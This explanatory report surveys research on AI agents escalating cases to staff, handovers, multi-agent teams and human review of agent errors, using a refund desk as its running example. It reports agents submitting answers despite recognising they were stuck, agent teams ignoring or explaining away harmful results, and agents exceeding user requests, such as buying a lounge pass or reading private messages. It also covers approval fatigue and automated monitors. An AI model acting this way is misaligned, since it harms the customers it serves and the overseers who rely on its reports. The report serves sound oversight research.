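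In the original tests in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%, and it asked about only 23% of the gaps. Results were worse on the software tasks, where no model scored above 10%. The GPT models usually did not notice that anything was missing, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. An agent that does this needs a rule that escalates the task when the agent expresses doubt.

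Many gaps appeared only once the work had begun. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could open the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. Checking requests on arrival would therefore miss many cases that need a person, even if it works well for requests that are plainly incomplete.

Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%. The scores appear to be the share of all 300 tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on the leaderboard but about 24% in the original tests, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The improvement within the leaderboard is still too large to dismiss.

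The scoring is strict because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of closing each gap would solve only about 66% of tasks with four gaps. The test is otherwise generous. The agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out, and it gets three attempts, while a refund agent normally gets one. Asking is still harder for agents than doing well-specified work. Claude Opus 5 scores 57% on HiL-Bench, but Scale Labs lists it at 99.4% on a set of fully specified software tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the software around the model differ.

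Agents do ask questions in everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's coding agent pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This doesn't show whether the agent asked the right questions.

Other benchmarks suggest that agents often don't know when to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 74 web tasks for simulated users, who phrased the requests in their own words and sometimes left things out. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had omitted. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not help, and its average task completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In 60% of the cases that scored worse than they did with the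 original request, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but still got something wrong, which a question would not necessarily have prevented.

Whether agents ask also depends on what is missing from their instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, with instructions that were either complete or had unclear or missing goals, background information or constraints, such as limits on what the agent may access. They used five models, four kinds of surrounding software and three attempts each, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was missing, agents finished only 14% of tasks, so the problem was easy to see. When the constraints were missing, they finished 78% but broke the intended rules in 95% of runs. The 95% overstates their carelessness, because agents can't be expected to follow rules they were never given. But when the rule was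 stated ambiguously, they still broke it in 53% of runs, compared with about 1% when it was clear.

Agents rarely asked about unclear constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received complete information, success would have risen by 24 percentage points when goals were missing but only about 3 points when constraints were missing. A refund agent that does not know which item the customer means will probably stall or ask, but one that is unsure whether it may pay could pay without asking. Enforcing a spending limit in program code is therefore safer than expecting the agent to ask about it.

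The software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools is often called a harness. In AM-Bench, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A company should therefore test the model and harness together, since changing the harness alone can change how many questions staff receive.

Training can make agents better at deciding whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions about real gaps and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though each test used only 30 new tasks. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. The gaps in that test were visible in the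 instruction itself, so they were easier to find than gaps that appear during the work.

### Handing over customers

Escalation is harder to judge in customer service because the customer may insist on a person. In a simulated airline case from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already taken place. The agent checks the booking, finds that the policy forbids a refund and correctly refuses, then transfers the case when the customer insists on a supervisor. *XYEval* counts the transfer as a failure, and it was not needed to reach the correct decision. But some companies promise customers a person on request, and some laws require it. An agent can handle such requests correctly only if the company has decided whether a request alone justifies a transfer.

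An agent built for a narrow purpose can escalate well. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes one that questions customers in a regulated business and decides where to send them. More than 90% of its handovers were appropriate, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed a person. The evaluation used synthetic scenarios, which may not resemble real customers. If 150 cases an hour needed a person, an agent that handed over 90% of them would still miss 15.

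### Teams of agents

Many companies divide work among several agents, such as one that reads the request, one that checks the policy and one that pays. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such teams act as safely as a single agent using the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both goals, so the researchers could see which one the agents gave up.

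Each team had a manager agent and eight programmer agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a team's safety on one kind of work is a poor guide to its safety on another.

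Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent on a team leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished software less often and found harmful results less often. When they found harmful results, they were less likely to try to fix them and more likely to ignore them, explain them away or treat them as another agent's job. Differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure is a statistical association based on another model's reading of the agents' records, so it does not prove what caused the gap. On the news task, the link was clear for only one model.

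Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. These included a group chat, having agents review one another's work, and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. Requiring the programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not solve the problem either. A likely reason is that an agent that never tests the finished product has no concerns to report.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work. With every model, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task it closed most of the gap, except with Opus 4.6. The lead made the team test and fix more, while the document seems to have made the agents more cautious without increasing testing. An independent ethics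 lead also helped on ten consulting tasks.

The study covered only Claude models, and no people took part, so it did not measure escalations to staff. But a team of agents that does not check its combined work will miss the cases that need a person. On a refund desk with several agents, one should check the whole case before payment and have the authority to stop the payment and send the case to staff.

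## What happens after a person takes over?

Staff can usually rescue a case that the agent simply couldn't solve, but they do much worse if the customer is already angry when they take over. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba.

### The Taobao experiment

In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment that Alibaba ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. The company randomly gave 302 of 647 customer service staff an AI agent to supervise, while the other 345 worked without one. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment, so the researchers could compare how the two groups changed.

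Software first picked out the chats that were standard enough for the agent, 5.8% of the total. In the treated group, the agent answered these chats under the supervision of an assigned staff member, who also handled other chats from start to finish. One monitoring program could call that person in if it detected frustration in the customer's wording, and another could do so if it detected a request beyond the agent's abilities. Staff could also step in on their own initiative, and whoever took over a chat kept it until it closed.

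According to the paper, eligible chats became 16.8% shorter with the agent, but their customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. On chats that the agent never touched, the treated staff's ratings rose by 0.091 points. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3% and ratings did not change significantly.

The effect on repeat contacts is less clear. Among customers with eligible chats, the share who came back about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But when Wang and colleagues compared staff hour by hour instead of day by day, the rise was 2.5 points and significant. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved. The ratings are also limited, because customers rated only 17% of chats.

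Wang and colleagues overstate the falls in chat duration. They analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A coefficient b multiplies duration by e^b, so the coefficient of −0.168 for eligible chats means a fall of 15.5%, not 16.8%. For chats that the agent finished alone, the paper reports a fall of 64.6%, but e^−0.646 is 0.524, so the fall is about 48%.

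To see when staff could help, the researchers sorted 11,069 agent-run chats by outcome and matched each with a similar chat that someone in the control group had handled without the agent. The table shows the differences, with corrected durations.

| Outcome | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4* | −0.01* |
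| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Takeover started by staff | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2* | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6* | −0.86 |

*Not significant at the 5% level.*

About 65% of the agent-run chats reached a person, so the agent alone completed about 2% of all chats. After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as those staff had served from the start, although their chats took longer. After an emotional escalation, customers gave much lower ratings and came back more often.

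Chats without escalation account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, because they were common and customers rated them poorly. These customers did not come back more often than other customers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the customers disliked how the agent communicated, not its solutions. If that is right, better escalation would have prevented less than half of the fall.

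### Why late takeovers go badly

Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, after the customer had become increasingly frustrated. Technical escalations and takeovers started by staff came much earlier. The monitoring program could detect frustration only once the customer showed signs of it, which was often after several useless exchanges.

Staff also seem to have put less effort into emotional escalations, sending an average of 8.9 messages after one, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. A language model that scored the transcripts rated staff as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 58% of technical ones. Staff asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions in emotional escalations, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

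However, the differences in effort are modest, and staff may have had less left to try. The paper also treats their smaller share of the exchanges (43%, against 65% after technical escalations) as a sign of low effort, but a person who takes over late will have a smaller share no matter how hard they work.

Random assignment makes the overall results causal, including the lower ratings on eligible chats and the higher ones elsewhere. The comparison of the four outcomes is weaker because it relies on matching chats by the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the first message, and the records of the customer and the staff member. An emotional escalation is by definition a chat in which the customer became frustrated, but the customer in the matched chat may have stayed calm. Part of the 0.93-point gap therefore reflects what went wrong before the takeover. The researchers also didn't randomize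 when staff stepped in, and staff who did so early may have picked chats they thought they could save. It is plausible that early takeover helps, but this experiment doesn't prove it.

Stronger evidence that damage can persist after a person takes over comes from a Chinese consumer lender. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied borrowers who had fallen behind on a payment for the second time. Staff called a randomly chosen half from the start. An automated caller rang the other half on days 2 to 5 after the due date, and staff took over on day 6. By day 5, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from the borrowers the AI had called. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but it was still 0.7 points after a year. The borrowers the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss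 each of their next 12 payments.

A poor start with a person, such as a first call at a weekend or from an inexperienced staff member, did not have the same effect, and the gap mostly closed within days. The AI callers in this experiment were much cruder than current agents, with scripted replies and an obviously synthetic voice, and the cases date from 2021 and 2022. Persuading people to repay a debt is also harder than giving them a refund. Because staff took over every case on the same day, the experiment can't show the best time to take over.

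The Taobao agent is old too. Alibaba developed it in May 2024, and it followed set procedures for standard problems. Its 65% rate of chats reaching a person is not a good forecast for a company using an agent in December 2026. The reactions of angry customers, and of the staff who take over their chats, have probably changed less than the technology.

The durations in the table are longer than the time staff spent on each chat. They run from the start of a chat to its end, so they include the agent's part and the time the customer spends typing. Staff also had about three chats open at once. In the experiment, the average chat lasted 462 seconds, and staff were active for 248 of those seconds.

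Although escalated chats lasted longer than the chats they were matched with, staff took part in only 5.1 to 5.5 exchanges after a takeover, compared with about 7.2 in the average chat. An escalation may therefore have needed less staff work than a whole chat. Wang and colleagues do not report active time for each outcome, or how long staff spent watching the agent. A manager who added 21% or 50% to handle time could badly misjudge how many staff are needed.

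### What should travel with the case

The Taobao experiment did not vary what staff saw when they took over. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes passing on the conversation, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task when the agent stopped. It also proposes a short explanation of what the agent was trying to do and which trigger fired. This is a sensible design, but the best measurements of how much such information helps come from agents taking over from other agents.

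In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 software tasks and had another agent continue from the same files. The second agent typically needed 57% to 59% fewer steps with a full log of the earlier work than with the files alone, and 20% to 46% fewer with written notes. But the notes significantly raised the share of tasks solved for only one of the three models tested.

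Missing information did the most harm when the first agent had failed a test and then changed something in response. The second agent could see the change but not the reason for it. Many exceptions on a refund desk are like this, because the agent has tried something before giving up.

The full log worked best for agents, but staff probably need notes. With the log included, the second agent's starting instructions ran to about 87,000 characters, which a person would need roughly an hour to read. With notes, they ran to about 10,000. A handover to staff should therefore begin with a few lines and keep the full record one click away. For the customer who paid for her coffee grinder with loyalty points, the note might read:

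*Wants $80 back for a cracked lid. Order and photograph checked. Nothing paid or promised. The policy does not cover purchases made with points. Decide whether to refund cash or points.*

The line about what the agent has paid or promised matters most, because staff need it to know which options are still open. On a desk with 150 escalations an hour, each extra minute of reading per escalation adds 2.5 hours of staff time every hour.

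In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a handover from a Google agent to physicians. The agent questioned patients but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or advice. It sent a physician a structured note, the full transcript and a draft message to the patient. The physician could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. Ten physicians had helped design the physician's screen, and some of them asked for the transcript.

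In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, the final decisions were better when the agent had prepared the material than when clinicians had prepared it under the same restrictions. The clinicians were not used to working this way, so the comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage. It is still good evidence that a physician can make sound decisions from the agent's material without repeating the whole interview.

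*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a trial of the same family of agents with real patients and live physician supervision. The agent ran in a separate web application with no link to the clinic's patient records. At a refund desk with the same arrangement, staff would have to copy order details from one screen to another, however good the agent's summary was.

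The best format also depends on who receives the handover. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a structured record of the task helped most models overall, but it raised one model's scores by 6 points on tasks that depended on the conversation and lowered them by 9 points on tasks that depended on tool use. Staff may differ as much in how well a format suits them, so a company should test its handover notes on the people who will use them.

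Sending staff a summary doesn't ensure that they understand it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at three commercial products, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce. All three can pass staff the conversation or a summary of it, but the paper found no evidence that any of them checks whether staff have understood it. For costly cases, a simple check would be to have the staff member confirm what needs to be decided before the system unlocks the payment.

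The customer also needs to know that a person has taken over. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas that covered 138 customer service staff and more than 250,000 conversations. An AI tool suggested replies, which helped staff respond 22% faster. But when a chatbot had failed to help a customer, very fast replies from staff made the customer suspect they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. Before slowing replies, an operation could try having staff give their name and mention a detail of the problem, although the summary does not report a test of that.

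### Who owns the case, and does it go back?

A case can get lost if the agent stops handling it and nobody takes over. Taobao avoided this by making a specific staff member responsible for each agent-run chat from the start, so a takeover did not change who was responsible. Vedadi and colleagues likewise left the physician accountable for every decision, even those the agent had drafted.

Many desks can't assign a person in advance, so they send escalations to a shared queue. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* treats each such transfer as an offer that someone has to accept. In its invented example, a shift leader going off duty offers three open cases to the next shift, with a note on each. One note includes a warning not to approve an agent's drafted reply as it stands, because it uses yesterday's shipping policy. The incoming leader then accepts the cases. None of these studies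 tests whether explicit acceptance prevents lost cases, but it would at least produce a list of unaccepted cases that a supervisor could check every few minutes.

There is equally little evidence on whether a case should return to the agent. Taobao staff kept the chats they took over, and the Chinese lender's staff typically kept their borrowers, but neither company tested the alternative. The right choice probably depends on why the case came to a person. If the agent needed only an approval or a missing fact, it can finish the work once a person provides it. If the customer was angry or had asked for a person, returning the case to the agent risks repeating the original failure. Each return is also another handover, so the agent needs a record of what the staff member decided and promised.

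### Turning resolved exceptions into rules

Once a staff member has decided how to refund loyalty points, the next such case should not need a person. To make that possible, the company has to record the decision, work out whether it applies more widely, and change the system without breaking something else. If 30 of these cases arrive each week and each takes 6 minutes, a new rule saves three hours of staff work weekly.

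Staff can record feedback on an AI tool's suggestions while they work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which an AI tool suggested replies to 40 customer service staff. For more than 5,000 cases, the staff marked which suggestion was better, whether they used it, whether its sources were relevant and what knowledge was missing. Each did this for about 11 cases a day and remained about as productive as colleagues who did not. Airbnb could then update its models in weeks, instead of the three months it had needed when it collected feedback separately.

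The clearest benefit was speed, but the updated system also found relevant documents more often. Reviewers judged 88.2% of its responses correct, up from 85.1%. Training on feedback collected the old way had already raised that figure to 86.8%, so less than half of the gain came from the new method.

Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of staff notes about missing knowledge when staff wrote them during the case, compared with 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. The delay made little difference for other kinds of feedback. A refund desk could therefore ask staff for one line about any missing knowledge before the case closes and collect the rest of their feedback when it is less busy.

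User complaints produce far less material than escalations. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (*Adaptive Data Flywheel*, 2025) collected only 495 negative examples in three months from an assistant that serves more than 30,000 Nvidia employees. Those examples still helped the team find and repair faults, but many dissatisfied users never report anything, whereas an escalation always leaves a record.

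The record also has to show what went wrong. In the customer-service system that Wu and colleagues describe, reviewers replay failed conversations to find the step that caused the error. In one set of 309 questions, the search found the right help article among its top 50 results 97% of the time but ranked it first only 56% of the time. Switching to another language model changed final accuracy by less than one percentage point. Retraining the article ranker raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5% on 200 conversations set aside for testing. Other causes may call for a new help article, a changed rule or further training of the model that makes the decision.

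Writing down a rule may not be enough to get an agent to follow it. *After the Fix* (2026) studied how one agent can pass on what it learned from a corrected mistake. In two cases, the second agent received a summary with an instruction to set a ticket's type to "task" but did not follow it. When it received a record of the first agent doing the work, it set the type correctly. Two cases are weak evidence, but adding a worked example to a new rule takes very little effort.

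Some resolved exceptions should not become rules. A staff member may make an exception to the refund policy for a recently bereaved customer, but if an agent learned from this to refund everyone who mentions a death, it would soon attract fraud. Someone with authority over the policy should decide which exceptions set a precedent. Before releasing the changed system, the company should test it on past cases, including those the old version handled correctly.

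### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

A company can have some staff only supervise agents and take over their cases, or it can give everyone a mix of supervision and ordinary work. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But specialists may gradually lose their knowledge of ordinary cases, and they would spend their days with customers the agent has already failed. On Taobao, about one in eight escalated chats was an emotional escalation, and some of the takeovers that staff started also involved upset customers.

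The experiment can't show which arrangement is better, because every treated staff member had a mixed role. It does show that adding the agent to such a role raised ratings on the chats that staff handled themselves. Staff also switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about 6 seconds less on other things during each one. Wang and colleagues infer that the agent freed attention for the rest of the work.

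This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Each treated staff member had only about two agent-run chats a day on average, and the agent handed most of those back, so it can't have freed much time. Pay may be part of the explanation. Staff earned the same for an eligible chat whether or not the agent handled it, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for the other chats. Staff may have put more effort into those other chats because better ratings there earned them more.

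The gain on ordinary chats was small but applied to 94% of all chats, while the larger loss applied only to the 6% that were eligible. If both effects stayed the same size, the loss would outweigh the gain once eligible chats exceeded about 18% of the total. The effects would change as the agent took on more work, but a company that gives most of its cases to agents still can't count on the net gain that Taobao found.

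When a company uses agents to free up its staff's attention, staff could also take on more chats at once. On Taobao, the number of chats they had open did not change significantly, but earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that multitasking can slow replies and reduce quality even as it raises output. Such a company should therefore limit how many chats each person has open.

Switching between work with and without AI can also affect morale. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal delivery company that introduced AI-suggested replies for chat in 2021, but not for phone calls or email. Staff who worked only in chat became happier. Those who also handled phone calls or email became less happy overall, because their mood fell on days when they worked without the tool. The tool helped staff write replies and did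 not pass them cases it had failed to resolve, so supervising an agent may feel quite different.

Rotating staff might keep some of the advantages of both arrangements. They could supervise agents for part of a shift, with few other chats open, and spend the rest on ordinary cases. None of these studies tested this, but a company could test it cheaply by assigning staff at random and comparing how early they step in, how often customers come back and how many staff leave.

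## Do people catch the errors that agents do not flag?

People catch some of these errors, but in recent experiments they missed anywhere from a quarter to most of them.

Escalation can't protect against an error that doesn't trigger it. Suppose an agent misreads the returns policy and refunds $80 for a coffee grinder that the customer broke herself. The agent is confident, the amount is under the limit and the customer is pleased, so nothing sends the case to a person. Agents tend to overestimate their accuracy, so a company should expect such cases.

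Four safeguards remain:

| Safeguard | When it works | Errors it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before the payment | All | Staff see every case, and their attention fades |
| Live monitoring | During the work | Those visible on the screen | Long periods in which nothing goes wrong |
| Random audit | After the payment | Those in the sample | Most errors fall outside the sample |
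| Customer complaints | After the payment | Those a customer notices and dislikes | Overpaid customers rarely complain |

Having staff approve every agent decision is expensive. Suppose agents complete 680 of the desk's 1,000 refund requests an hour without a person, and 3% of those, about 20, are wrong. If staff reviewed all 680 and caught 80% of the errors, they would prevent about 16 an hour, saving roughly $980 at $60 per error. The reviews would cost $4,080 at $6 each. Full review would save money only if more than 12.5% of the agents' decisions were wrong, or if errors cost much more.

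Complaints cost little to collect, but a company that relies on them will learn much more about its harsh errors than its generous ones. A customer who is wrongly refused will often write again, while one who wrongly gets $80 probably won't.

### Why people stop looking

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem in process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The paper cites vigilance experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer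 makes them faster and weighs more factors than the person can. At 680 refunds an hour, someone watching the agents would see a new decision about every five seconds.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means relying too much on a system's advice, which leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system does not point out. Both affect experts as well as novices. The review found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, so a memo telling staff to be careful is unlikely to help much.

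How often wrong AI advice misleads people varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them. The experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the advice, which may have helped.

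Cardiologists usually identified a model's fabrications in the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Specialists who examine one case at length are better placed to catch errors than staff who approve refunds all day.

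People also correct wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If approving a refund takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, staff will probably approve too many refunds.

### How well people review agents' work

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. The agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests, and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.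 Users do reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. OpenAI also reports that users of its coding agent approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check.

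People catch more unsafe requests when they are shown more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows. On a refund desk, a $20 credit could look just as harmless if the approver can't see that it is the customer's fifth that day. With a short description, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests. With the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 33%, but the median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. With a summary linking the relevant steps, they approved 24% and took 33 seconds, although the difference between the summary and the log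 could be due to chance. Approvals of safe requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86% with the summary.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these. However, 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, so some approvals may have reflected what people actually wanted.

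*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Half the answers were wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. The detailed results imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new display also made participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, perhaps because it showed a green tick beside requirements that the agent had wrongly assessed as met.

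In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an agent to write short programs, some of which had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed one, they usually still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most checked the program, but often in a way that could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it.

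The table compares the results. The time for programs includes getting the agent to write them.

| What people reviewed | Share of cases with a hidden or unsafe error | Errors caught | Average or median time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in a coding session | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Requests with a short description | 50% | 45% | 16 seconds |
| Requests with a full log | 50% | 68% | 39 seconds |
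| Requests with a linked summary | 50% | 76% | 33 seconds |
| Everyday actions, all needing approval | 39% | 60% | 8 seconds |
| Answers from a web agent | 50% | 54% | 3.8 minutes |
| Short programs | 33% | 39% | About 8 minutes |

The test with the fewest errors had by far the lowest catch rate. The tests differ in other ways, but this fits what Bainbridge described, and it suggests that the other tests overstate the share of errors people would catch at a desk where 3% of refunds are wrong. Researchers have studied real work much less. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded errors while a person and a team of agents ran three real experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors.

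### What a random audit can show

Suppose staff audit 5% of the 680 automated refunds each hour, or 34 refunds. The sample will contain about one of the 20 errors. If staff catch 80% of the errors in the sample, they will find about 0.8 an hour, or 4% of all errors, and those refunds may already have been paid.

The audit is much more useful for measuring the error rate. In a week of five eight-hour days, staff would audit 1,360 refunds and find about 33 errors, or 2.4%. Dividing that by the 80% catch rate gives an estimated error rate of 3%, plus or minus about one percentage point. But the estimate depends on knowing the catch rate. If staff caught only 40% of errors and the company still assumed 80%, they would find errors in 1.2% of refunds, and the company would estimate an error rate of 1.5%, half the true rate.

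An audit that finds no errors also doesn't show that there are none, only that they are probably rare. If a share p of refunds is wrong and reviewers miss nothing, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 random cases therefore suggests, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, that limit rises to about 1.25%. At 34 audits an hour, 300 cases take about nine hours. Showing that a rare but serious error affects fewer than one case in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases with no such error found, or about 11 eight-hour days, even if reviewers miss nothing.

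The cases must be chosen at random for this to work. If staff audit only large refunds, they may stop more costly errors, but they will learn nothing about errors in small ones. A company can audit both a random sample and the large refunds if it keeps the results separate.

### Can better review catch more?

Yan found that giving people fewer decisions did not make them more careful. For some participants, a model screened the 18 actions and passed on only 10, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 54% of the seven, no better than the 60% among people who were asked about every action, though they spent about 22 seconds less in total. Others set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and blocked only 40% of the seven actions, mostly because they approved them when asked. Some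 of this last group joined later without random assignment, but the results are still a reason not to assume that people will pay more attention to fewer prompts. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that better evidence in each prompt helps more.

Hiding the AI's advice when it is likely to be wrong has had mixed results. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own, 50% with wrong AI predictions and 55% when the system withheld those predictions. But withholding them increased false negatives.

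A check by a second model has the strongest results so far. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six that it had let through, so adding their review would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. In an earlier test, the check caught 83% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If a checker did equally well on refunds, it would catch about 17 of the 20 errors an hour and wrongly stop about three correct payments.

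Refunds may be harder to check, because a second model that reads the same outdated policy can make the same mistake. If a flag merely sends staff another approval request, they may approve many of the errors, as Yan's participants did. The system should instead hold the payment until someone gives a specific reason to release it. A company still needs people to audit what the checker passes, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

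None of these studies tested whether routinely planting errors keeps reviewers alert. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier programs had failed. Practice may explain part of the gain, and any effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are too small to be conclusive.

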